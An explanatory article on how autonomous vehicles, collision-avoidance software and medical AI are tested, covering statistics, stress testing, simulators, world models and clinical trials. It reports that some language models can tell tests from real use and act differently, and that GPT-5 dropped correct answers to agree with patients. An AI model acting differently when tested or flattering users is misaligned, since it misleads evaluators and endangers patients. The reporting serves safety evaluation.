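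Some engineers hoped to avoid long testing by using reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how much a program improves as testers find and fix its faults. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as researchers removed the first six faults. If that trend continued, they would need to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

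Common faults appear first, so the later ones are harder to find and less worth fixing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety systems, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such low failure rates by testing.

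Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same target in about 16 months. A grid adviser that plans for the next day is closer to this case than a car is. But the engineers would need about 400 million realistic grid states and a way to check each answer, so the quality of the simulation would limit what the tests could show.

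### Can earlier evidence reduce the testing?

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian methods use what is known about a system before the test, and they give the probability that its failure rate is below some limit. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the test results.

With few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Statisticians have several "noninformative" priors for people who do not want to assume anything, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that these can give conflicting advice. For 20 bleeds without a miss, a uniform prior gives an upper bound of 13% on the miss rate, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 9%.

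Conservative Bayesian inference asks less of the assessor. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the design has met its goal." They then search all the priors that fit this belief for the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. Let ε be the failure rate the designers aimed for, θ the confidence before testing that they achieved it, and p the higher rate that the test must rule out. After n trials without a failure, the assessor can be at least this confident that the true rate is no higher than p:

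θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The formula places all the belief that the system meets its goal at ε, the highest failure rate that would still meet it, and all the doubt just above p, where a bad system would be most likely to go undetected.

For the scan reader, suppose the goal is to miss 0.1% of bleeds, the test must rule out a miss rate above 1%, and the assessor starts 80% confident in the goal. After 173 bleeds without a miss, the first term is 0.8 × 0.999^173, or 0.673, and the second is 0.2 × 0.99^173, or 0.035. The confidence is 0.673 ÷ 0.708, which is 95%. Other starting points give very different numbers:

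| Confidence in the goal before testing | Bleeds needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 20% | 479 |

The rule of three requires about 300 failure-free tests, whatever the assessor believes beforehand. Zhao and colleagues found that, for cars, an assessor with more prior confidence needs less testing. An assessor who was 90% confident that the cars met a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers needed 69 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as humans. An assessor who was only 10% confident needed 476 million miles.

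One objection is that the result depends too much on the prior, meaning the assessor's confidence before testing. An assessor who starts 95% confident that the goal is met needs no tests at all, and a company that wants to launch has an incentive to be confident. One of the researchers replied to this objection in a December 2025 post to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list for safety engineers. The researcher argued that it is unrealistic to treat mileage as the only evidence, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. The researcher also conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on how much confidence the assessor can justify beforehand.

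Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on the proportion of similar systems passing similar checks that turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This works well for a simple emergency braking channel that engineers can verify by conventional means, but poorly for a learned model, because few comparable models have long records. The method does at least express the assumption as a single number that a regulator can challenge.

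A single death would greatly increase the testing required. With 90% prior confidence, it would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by Zhao and colleagues' formula. The most pessimistic prior assumes that a successful design is so safe that a death would be almost inexplicable, so a death counts heavily against the car. This caution also carries a risk, since wrongly rejecting a safer car leaves people exposed to human drivers, as Kalra and Paddock point out.

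Salako and Muhammad show that the worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed. For example, the worst-case prior for a claim that the failure rate is below some limit differs from the one for a claim that the system will complete its next thousand uses without failure. An assessor who reuses the first prior for the second claim may get an answer that is too optimistic.

### What happens to the count when the software changes?

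Strictly, an update resets the count to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse the program could become. A 2025 Waymo release, for example, made cars set off beside stopped school buses. At 4 million miles a week, a version used for six weeks covers 24 million miles, less than a tenth of what Kalra and Paddock required.

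Waymo's safety page combines the miles from all its releases. Waymo says that splitting them would leave too few miles for each release to support firm conclusions, and that researchers routinely pool different makers' products when they study a technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but it can't show that the newest version is safe. Waymo relies on a separate assessment of each release for that.

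To carry old results over, an assessor needs a reason to think the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how strong that reason has to be. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim above with 90% prior confidence:

- If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles.
- If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million.
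- If the assessor is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because there was strong confidence in the old version's design, but only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city that it believes is no more dangerous.

An assessor can more easily justify a figure of 99% if the update leaves an independent safety channel alone than if the company has retrained the whole model. The scan reader is also easier to retest, because its developer can run the new version on the same 300 stored bleeds within hours. A car's developer cannot simply replay old drives, because a car that brakes earlier changes what other road users do next. But if the scan reader's developers keep adjusting the software until it passes on the same 300 scans, a clean result becomes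 weak evidence of how it will perform on new patients.

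## How does stress testing find failures that ordinary testing misses?

A test fleet on ordinary roads spends nearly all its time in easy conditions, which is why a company would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars rarely kill anyone. The system probably fails in a few of the situations it could meet, so engineers use stress testing to search for those situations in as few runs as possible. They do most of the searching in simulation, where nobody gets hurt.

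Stanford AI Lab lists three aims of searching for failures: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, or estimating how likely failure is. A method that works well for one aim can be useless for another.

### Hazards without a fault

Many of the failures that stress tests uncover involve no broken part. ISO 26262, the standard behind the ASIL ratings, covers faults in a car's electronics. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when everything works as built. It attributes these hazards to "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits to what the system can do. It also covers misuse that the maker could have foreseen. The 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who thinks a function is on when it is off.

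In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) let a program vary the conditions in a driving simulator and found that dense fog disabled the car's perception, so the car stopped in the middle of its drive. The ISO 21448 term for a condition like this fog is "triggering condition".

The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely:

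| | The car is safe | The car is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers know the scenario** | Check that it stays safe after changes | Change the design or narrow the operating domain, then test again |
| **Engineers do not know the scenario** | Nothing to fix | Search for such scenarios, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that verification deals with known hazardous scenarios and validation with unknown ones. A successful stress test reveals an unknown hazard, which engineers can then fix.

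Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so the standard calls for evidence that the risk from them meets a limit set in advance, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). A random sample of real driving can provide this evidence through the rule of three, but a search that finds no failures cannot, because it may have missed the scenarios where failures occur.

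### Catalogues and sweeps

The simplest stress test is a fixed catalogue of scenarios. Hodge and colleagues describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a car speed of 20 to 40 mph and a pedestrian appearing 10 to 40 metres ahead. A concrete scenario has an exact value for everything, such as 31 mph and 18 metres, so a simulator can run it.

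*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) builds families of scenarios by combining 21 driving behaviours with different operating conditions, and gives each family pass and fail criteria. Engineers can use this kind of catalogue to compare two versions of the software on the same tests. But it contains only scenarios that somebody thought of, and developers can keep adjusting the software until it passes, as they could with the 300 stored scans.

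In a parameter sweep, testers vary one or more values across a range. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how much sensor noise an AI driving planner can tolerate. A single noise limit for all driving was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios, so the paper proposes a separate limit for each.

Sweeps work only for a few parameters. Three parameters with ten values each give 1,000 combinations, which take 17 minutes at one simulation per second. Ten parameters give 10 billion combinations, which take 317 years.

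### Searching for any failure

Falsification uses an optimiser to search for failures without trying every combination of test conditions. Testers choose a number that measures how close the system came to failing, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. Suppose one run leaves a gap of 2.1 metres. The optimiser makes the pedestrian walk slightly faster, and the gap shrinks to 1.6 metres, so it increases the walking speed again. It continues until the gap reaches zero, which is a collision, or it runs out of time. Some optimisers occasionally accept a change that widens the gap, because otherwise they could get stuck at a near miss.

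The optimiser needs only the inputs and the result, so testers can use it on software whose workings they cannot see. Corso, Moss and colleagues note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that such systems are often too complex for formal verification. However, falsification generally can't prove that a system has no failures.

Stress testing can also produce failures that nobody could prevent. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. An optimiser that looks only for collisions may return many crashes like this, and a developer can learn little from them.

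Hodge and colleagues use language models to make the scenarios more realistic. One model proposes a scenario from the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings, and a second model criticises it. A simulator then runs the improved version. If the result is an edge case, the program creates similar scenarios; otherwise, it tries something new. They report that the process, which runs on a laptop, found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods. However, nobody knows how often a scenario invented by a language model would occur in real life, so testers can't calculate a failure rate from the results.

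### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the failures that are most likely to happen. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest score. Here the program chooses the disturbances, such as the other pilot's manoeuvres, and the score for an encounter has three parts:

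- The program earns a large bonus if two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision.
- If they do not, it loses points equal to the closest distance between them.
- At every step, it adds the logarithm of the probability of what happened in that step.

The probabilities of successive events multiply, so their logarithms add. The last part of the score is therefore higher for more likely paths to a collision. For example, a path with two events of probability 0.1 each has a total probability of 0.01, so it scores better than a path with one event of probability 0.001.

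The researchers received ACAS X as compiled software and could not see its internal state. Their program controlled the simulated pilots indirectly. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the program chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators, and the simulator turned these seeds into manoeuvres.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft for near mid-air collisions, and found them in 18. The starting positions came from a statistical model of American air traffic. The pilots always obeyed the software, but took five seconds to react to the first instruction and three seconds to react to later ones. In one encounter, the software told a pilot to climb, and the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began to climb. The software reversed its instruction,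 but the pilot's delay left too little time.

In another encounter, one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended unusually fast. Lee and colleagues considered this combination very rare in practice, yet its probability density under the traffic model was about 12 times that of the altitude crossing. These densities only roughly indicate how often an encounter happens, so experts still need to review what the search finds.

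The 18% find rate does not measure the risk of a collision, because the starting positions were already likely to lead to a conflict and the search then steered the aircraft towards one. The search may also have missed collisions in the other 82 encounters.

To estimate the risk, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated large sets of encounters without steering them towards a collision. In a set of about 6 million, a later version of ACAS X had one near mid-air collision per 5,700 encounters, compared with one per 4,600 for TCAS, the existing system. In another set of 100,000, the rates were one per 53 for ACAS X and one per 24 for TCAS. ACAS X did better in both sets, but its estimated risk differed by a factor of about 100 between them, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about which encounters occur.

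Lee and colleagues also created a version of adaptive stress testing that compares two systems. It runs both from the same seeds and looks for encounters in which only the new system fails. This would suit software updates like the one that made Waymo's cars set off beside stopped school buses, because a developer wants to know what an update has made worse. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships, where the disturbances could include weather and sensor noise.

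### From failures to a failure rate

Importance sampling can estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use from tests that are deliberately too hard. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real life, and q(x) its probability in the tests. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is:

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the tests that failed

If testers make a scenario 1,000 times more common than in real life, they count each failure in it as a thousandth of a failure.

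Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on one drive in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of these cases. The true rate is one collision per 100,000 drives, so 1,000 ordinary test drives would probably include none. If testers make a pedestrian step out in half of 1,000 simulated drives, they would expect 50 collisions. To correct for the extra pedestrians, they weight each collision by the real frequency of a pedestrian stepping out divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated collision rate is then 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000. Ordinary testing would need about 5 million drives to produce 50 collisions.

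The method requires testers to know p(x), the probability of each scenario in real driving. If they assume that pedestrians step out on one drive in 10,000 but the true rate is one in 1,000, the estimate will be ten times too low, however many simulations they run. The tests must also include every kind of scenario in which the car could fail. If they leave out fog, for example, the estimate won't include crashes caused by fog.

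Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied this to whole traffic scenes. A scene has too many variables for anyone to choose a good q(x) by hand, so they trained a neural network to do it. The surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments the network makes one of them cut in or brake, with a known probability. Almost all moments in traffic are uneventful and useless for training, so the researchers trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible. In their basic experiment, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

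Each test in that experiment was a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane highway. With normal traffic, the car crashed about once in 6 million tests. Estimating that rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, would take 190 million tests, enough for about 30 crashes. With the trained traffic, the car crashed about once in 310 tests, and the researchers needed 91,000 tests on average for the same precision, about 2,100 times fewer. They also ran 234 million tests with normal traffic to check the method, and the two estimates agreed. For drives of 25 km, the method needed about 940 times fewer tests.

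The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and added virtual traffic around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculated that normal traffic would have required about 25 million and 21 million tests. The paper's largest claimed speed-up, around 100,000 times, comes from these track tests.

The savings are real, but they exclude the work of training the simulated traffic. The estimate is "unbiased" only in that it matches what the same simulator would give with normal traffic. If the simulated drivers behave differently from real ones, both estimates are wrong. Feng and colleagues varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, and they list weather among the conditions still to add, so they could not have estimated how often a car would meet a flooded road.

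Harder tests don't always give a more accurate estimate of the crash rate. Training the traffic with a more common form of reinforcement learning made crashes much more frequent during training, but the tests underestimated the true crash rate.

### How do engineers check the simulator?

All these methods search a simulator, so they can find failures that would not happen on the road and miss some that would. The established check is to run the same manoeuvre in the simulator and in a real vehicle and measure the difference. Engineers can compare the simulated brakes and steering with track tests, the simulated sensors with recordings from real ones, and the simulated traffic with data on how people drive.

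Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop on a wet track, but only 22 metres in the simulator. If a pedestrian steps out 24 metres ahead, the simulated car stops with 2 metres to spare, while the real one hits the pedestrian. The same 3-metre error would hardly matter in a test of whether the car recognises a stop sign. According to *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026), the principle behind accrediting a simulator is that it has to be accurate enough for a stated use, but need not be as realistic as possible.

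Engineers can check a simulated crash by repeating it on a track, usually with a dummy, so a crude simulator can be good enough for finding faults. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which a crude simulator exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. Engineers have no such check for crashes that the simulator failed to produce, so a claim that the system is safe requires much stronger evidence that the simulator is accurate.

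ISO 21448 gives little guidance on how to combine different kinds of test. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, written by the industry standards body ASAM before ISO 21448 was finalised, criticised the draft for not explaining how simulation should fit with track tests and real driving.

Some language models can distinguish a test from real use, so a system built on one may behave differently in a simulator than in service.

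### Simulators that learn from video

Engineers build conventional simulators by hand, so unusual scenes take a lot of work to create. Several companies now use world models instead, which are AI models that learn from recorded driving to generate what the car's sensors would pick up next, given what the car does. The driving software reacts to the generated images, and the model then generates the next ones.

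In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that can start from a real event, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way, and continue it with generated camera and lidar images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a world model that runs in real time and is meant to simulate rare weather and unpredictable pedestrians. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes one that the carmaker Xiaomi uses to test its driving software.

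A world model is harder to check than a conventional simulator. It has no explicit physics to inspect, and it generates events for which there is no recording to compare. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones before it:

1. The generated video looks realistic.
2. The scene responds to what the car does.
3. The developer states the conditions and length of time for which the responses are accurate, and the simulator rejects tests outside those limits.
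4. Engineers can work out whether the simulator or the car caused a failure.
5. Within the stated limits, cars that do well in the simulator also do well in reality.

They argue that a test result counts as evidence of safety only at the fifth level. They then measured two openly available models on parts of the first three levels, using 400 clips:

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
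| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of clips in which the car made the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average error in the car's path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| How long the average error stayed within half a lane | 1.6 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

Vista's video was slightly more realistic by the usual measure, but Epona followed commands much better, so a developer who chose by appearance would have picked the worse simulator. Neither model could support a test of an event five seconds ahead. Two models are too few to show how often the more realistic one is the worse simulator, and the companies' newer systems may be more accurate.

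World models can also generate too few crashes. The recordings they learn from contain almost none, because test drivers usually brake in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested the effect with 100 videos of real accidents. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave each model an image from about half a second before the crash and the path the car actually took. Vista generated a crash in 9 of the 100 cases, and a model called GEM in 12. When a model generated no crash, it was most often because the car left the path it was given, for instance by slowing down. In other cases the gap between the vehicles stopped closing, or the other vehicle vanished.

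A dangerous car could pass a stress test in such a simulator because the simulator removed the crashes. When the researchers trained a new model on a mixture of ordinary driving and accident videos, it generated a crash in 86 of the 100 cases. The comparison somewhat favours the new model because the test videos, though different from its training videos, came from the same collection. The new model also did better in a small test with a real van.

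In that test, a person drove the van towards a dummy that crossed the road on a cart. At ten moments in each of six trials, a program chose whether to brake or drive on, using predictions from either the new world model or Vista. Once the dummy had entered the van's path, the program chose to brake every time with the new model and 30% of the time with Vista. Before the dummy entered the path, the program chose to brake unnecessarily in 10% of cases with the new model and never with Vista.

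The new model also generated false crashes, in 4 of 50 accident-free clips from the accident collection and in no more than 1 of 100 clips from an ordinary driving collection. Even a 1% rate of false crashes would be far too high for estimating how often a car crashes. Feng and colleagues' simulated car crashed about once in 6 million short drives, so that 1% rate would produce about 60,000 false crashes for every true one.

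Researchers have begun to check more directly whether failures seen in a world model also occur outside it. *WorldFailBench* (2026) runs the same robot controller from the same starting conditions in a world model and in a reference simulator or on a physical robot. It then compares the type of failure and the stage of the task at which it occurs. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a world model to predict which test conditions would make a trained agent fail. Errors in these predictions do less damage if engineers rerun the predicted failures in a simulator they have already checked, or on a track.

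## How is medical AI tested before patients depend on it?

Developers of medical AI rely less on simulation than car makers do, because hospitals keep scans from patients whose diagnoses are now known. A developer can test new scan-reading software on thousands of these scans without endangering anyone. But good results on stored scans don't show that patients will benefit, so researchers also run studies in conditions closer to everyday care. The table lists the stages of testing in their usual order, though few products go through all of them.

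| Study | What researchers do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the software on stored scans kept out of training | Accuracy on familiar kinds of scan | Accuracy at other hospitals |
| External validation | Repeat the test on scans from another place or time | Whether accuracy carries over | How doctors will use the output |
| Subgroup analysis | Report results separately by age, sex, scanner or type of bleed | Weaknesses that an average hides | Much about groups with few cases |
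| Usability study | Watch staff use the software on sample cases | Confusing displays, time saved, too much trust | How staff behave on a busy night |
| Silent trial | Run it on live cases and hide the output | Accuracy on today's patients and equipment | Any effect on care |
| Prospective study | Let doctors use it and follow new patients | What happens in real use | Whether the software caused it |
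| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients or days get it | Whether it changes care or health | Whether other hospitals or versions would match |

### Why can an accurate scan reader raise so many false alarms?

Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the software flags, and specificity is the share of clear scans that it leaves unflagged. A radiologist looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value instead, which is the share of flags that are right. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged scans that are clear.

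*Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) measured all four for RAPID ICH, a commercial tool that checks scans for bleeding inside the skull. The external validation used 844 consecutive emergency scans from a Danish hospital, and two senior neuroradiologists decided which showed a bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed |
|---|---|---|
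| Flagged | 55 | 203 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 578 |

The software flagged 55 of the 63 bleeds, a sensitivity of 87%, and correctly cleared 578 of the 781 cases without a bleed, a specificity of 74%. Only 55 of its 258 flags were right, a positive predictive value of 21%. Its negative predictive value was 99%, but software that never flagged anything would have scored 93%. A first-year trainee radiologist caught 60 of the bleeds and raised 72 false alarms.

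When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, cleared this version, the reported sensitivity was 89.9% and the specificity 94.3%. If those figures held everywhere, the effect of rarer bleeds described earlier would look like this, per thousand scans:

| Share of scans with a bleed | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
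| 52%, as in one earlier study of RAPID ICH | 467 | 27 | 94% |
| 7.5%, as in the Danish hospital | 67 | 53 | 56% |
| 1%, an invented figure for routine outpatients | 9 | 56 | 14% |

Rarity alone would therefore cut the predictive value from 94% to 56%. The further fall to 21% came almost entirely from the lower specificity. The neuroradiologists traced most of the false alarms to thickened membranes, calcium deposits, tumours and the after-effects of surgery. Calcium deposits become more common with age, and half the patients were over 67, so a test on younger patients might not have revealed the problem.

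The Danish results apply to version 1.0 of RAPID ICH. Antulov and colleagues cite a study of version 3.0 that found a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 99.5% in a group where 10.7% of scans had bleeds. But accuracy often drops on outside data. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review in which 81% of published external validations of radiology AI found lower accuracy. In about a quarter, the AUC fell by at least 0.10. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random scan with the disease higher than a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

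Average accuracy can also hide weaker performance on some types of case. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 45 studies. Commercial products detected 95% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 85% of epidural bleeds, which lie just inside the skull. Only four studies of commercial products reported on epidural bleeds, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%.

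### How do researchers stress-test imaging models?

External validation can show that accuracy has fallen, but the cause may be unclear because the patients, scanners and staff all differ at once. In a stress test, researchers change one thing at a time.

*Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* describes a test on a phantom, a physical model of a patient's head with three aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery). Researchers scanned it repeatedly at different radiation doses and used two methods to turn the raw data into images. A commercial AI product found one aneurysm in 93% of the scans, another in 75% and the third in only 2%. The third was in an artery at the base of the brain, and the researchers suggest that the training data contained too few like it. The product also became inconsistent at doses below 7 or 8 milligrays, depending on the image method, while neuroradiologists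 could see all three aneurysms at any dose above 2 milligrays. Because every scan was of the same phantom, differences between patients can't explain the inconsistency, but the test doesn't show how often it would happen with patients.

More often, researchers alter stored images by adding noise, rotating them or changing the contrast. These tests take little work, but models may pass them too easily because developers often make the same changes to the training images. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) instead uses a generative model to redraw a patient's X-ray or mammogram as if it came from a different scanner. Its results matched real losses of accuracy better than those of the simpler tests. As with simulated roads, though, the test depends on the quality of the generator, which might remove a small tumour along with the marks of the old scanner.

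### How do they stress-test language models?

A language model may do well on a medical test because it has memorised published questions or learned which answers tend to be right. Researchers check for this by removing information the model should need to answer correctly.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models at Microsoft Research, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the older GPT-4o. Newer generations have since replaced these models. The questions were multiple choice and paired a short case with a medical image. The team chose 175 questions that, according to clinicians, required the image. With five options each, random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored as follows:

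| Change to the questions | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 38% |
| Answers shuffled | 71% | 32% |
| All four wrong answers replaced with irrelevant ones | 91% | 20% |

GPT-5 scored almost twice as well as random guessing on questions it should not have been able to answer. Its score fell to the level of guessing when the wrong answers were irrelevant, which suggests that the original options had helped it identify the correct ones. The effect of shuffling the answer options is less clear, because GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without the image and eight more with it, and changes that small could be luck.

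The team also replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%. The team acknowledges that some of the new images may simply have been harder to read.

GPT-4o scored 3% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing would be the safest response if an image failed to load in a hospital, but it led to the worst score on the test. A benchmark that gives no credit for refusing can rank a safer model below a more dangerous one.

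In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave seven models 240 written cases, first in a tidy version and then with one of six changes, such as irrelevant detail, everyday language, strong emotion or events out of order. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and several versions of Qwen3. On one set of tidy cases testing whether a model could tell what was most urgent, five of the seven got 39 out of 40 right.

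The models differed much more when patients contradicted the evidence, for example by denying that they drank when blood tests pointed to alcohol. GPT-5 abandoned 9 of the 33 answers it got right in the tidy version, and DeepSeek abandoned 2 of 34. A small Qwen3 model abandoned 9 of 33, but 14 of 28 after its developers trained it further on medical text. The paper suggests that GPT-5 abandoned correct answers because its training rewarded agreeable ones, but it does not test this, and the numbers are small.

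A model's stable answers are a good sign only if it is also using the facts of the case. A compressed Qwen model rarely changed its answers, but when researchers added irrelevant detail, it extracted far less of the useful information than GPT-5 did.

None of the six changes tests a long conversation, such as one in which a patient mentions chest pain early on and then describes something else for the next twenty messages. A chatbot for patients would need a separate test for this.

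### What do silent trials find?

In 2020 a hospital team in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's AUC fell from 0.90 on stored images to 0.50 on 523 new kidney examinations. This was no better than guessing, because the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

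The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and that more of the affected kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. Then they noticed that the training images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, which store an image differently. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUC to about 0.85. The retrospective test could not have revealed this fault, because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

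After retraining the model, the team ran a second silent trial on 711 examinations. The AUC was about 0.91, and the model flagged at least 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery but also nearly half of those that didn't. The first version led to no unnecessary operations on infants because the doctors never saw its output.

Language models can also do worse on live cases than on stored ones. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to find side effects of cancer drugs in doctors' notes. Its F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the system misses side effects or reports false ones. For current side effects, it scored 0.92 to 0.93 on 263 stored notes, but 0.72 on 884 new notes in a three-month silent trial. The researchers attribute the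 fall to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients.

They then ran a usability study, which measured effects on staff that the silent trial could not. Seventeen research staff reviewed notes with and without the system. With it, the median time per note fell from 7.1 minutes to 4.0, and the staff agreed with one another more often. They also got more notes completely right, though this result was barely significant, and their accuracy in grading severity did not clearly improve.

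Hospitals run silent trials in very different ways. A review led by researchers in Adelaide found no clear guidelines for them, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidelines, hopes silent trials will become mandatory, according to the trade magazine mivision.

### Do patients get treated sooner?

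Even a perfectly accurate scan reader would be of little use if radiologists already read every scan immediately. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports how long scans waited at an American hospital that used a scan reader. Flagged outpatient scans waited a median of 35 minutes, compared with 326 minutes for unflagged ones. In the emergency department, the figures were 14 and 16 minutes, so there was little time to save. The comparison was not randomised, and radiologists may have read flagged scans sooner partly because those patients were more obviously ill.

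Randomisation removes that problem. In the LungIMPACT trial, five English hospital trusts used AI to examine chest X-rays requested by family doctors. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The product was qXR 4.0, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* reports that it had high sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests.

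Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. AI prioritisation reduced the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan, the next step in diagnosis, was 53 days with or without it. The 558 patients with lung cancer got their diagnosis after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

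Woznitza told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, that the result was due to a bottleneck after X-rays are reported. Patients still had to wait for a CT appointment and a clinic slot, and only 172 had a CT scan on the day of their X-ray.

In 2024 Woznitza reported that early data showed a significant reduction in the time to CT, from 32 days to 27, according to AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*. The reduction did not appear in the full trial.

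LungIMPACT tested only the change in the queue. Radiologists had the AI every day of the trial, so the comparison can't show whether it helps them find more cancers. It might, because in 53 of the patients with cancer, the software had classified the X-ray as abnormal and the radiologist had not. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had classified it as abnormal.

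*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reports that 70 of 86 published trials of medical AI had positive main results. That share may overstate how often medical AI succeeds in trials, because researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures.

### How much of this evidence exists when a product goes on sale?

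Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. For 505 of them, or 56%, the documents reported a clinical performance study. For 218 they stated that there had been none, and for the other 180 they left the matter unclear. Of the 505 reported studies:

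- 193 were retrospective
- 41 were prospective but not randomised
- 12 were randomised, which is 2.4% of the studies and 1.3% of all devices
- 259 had no stated design

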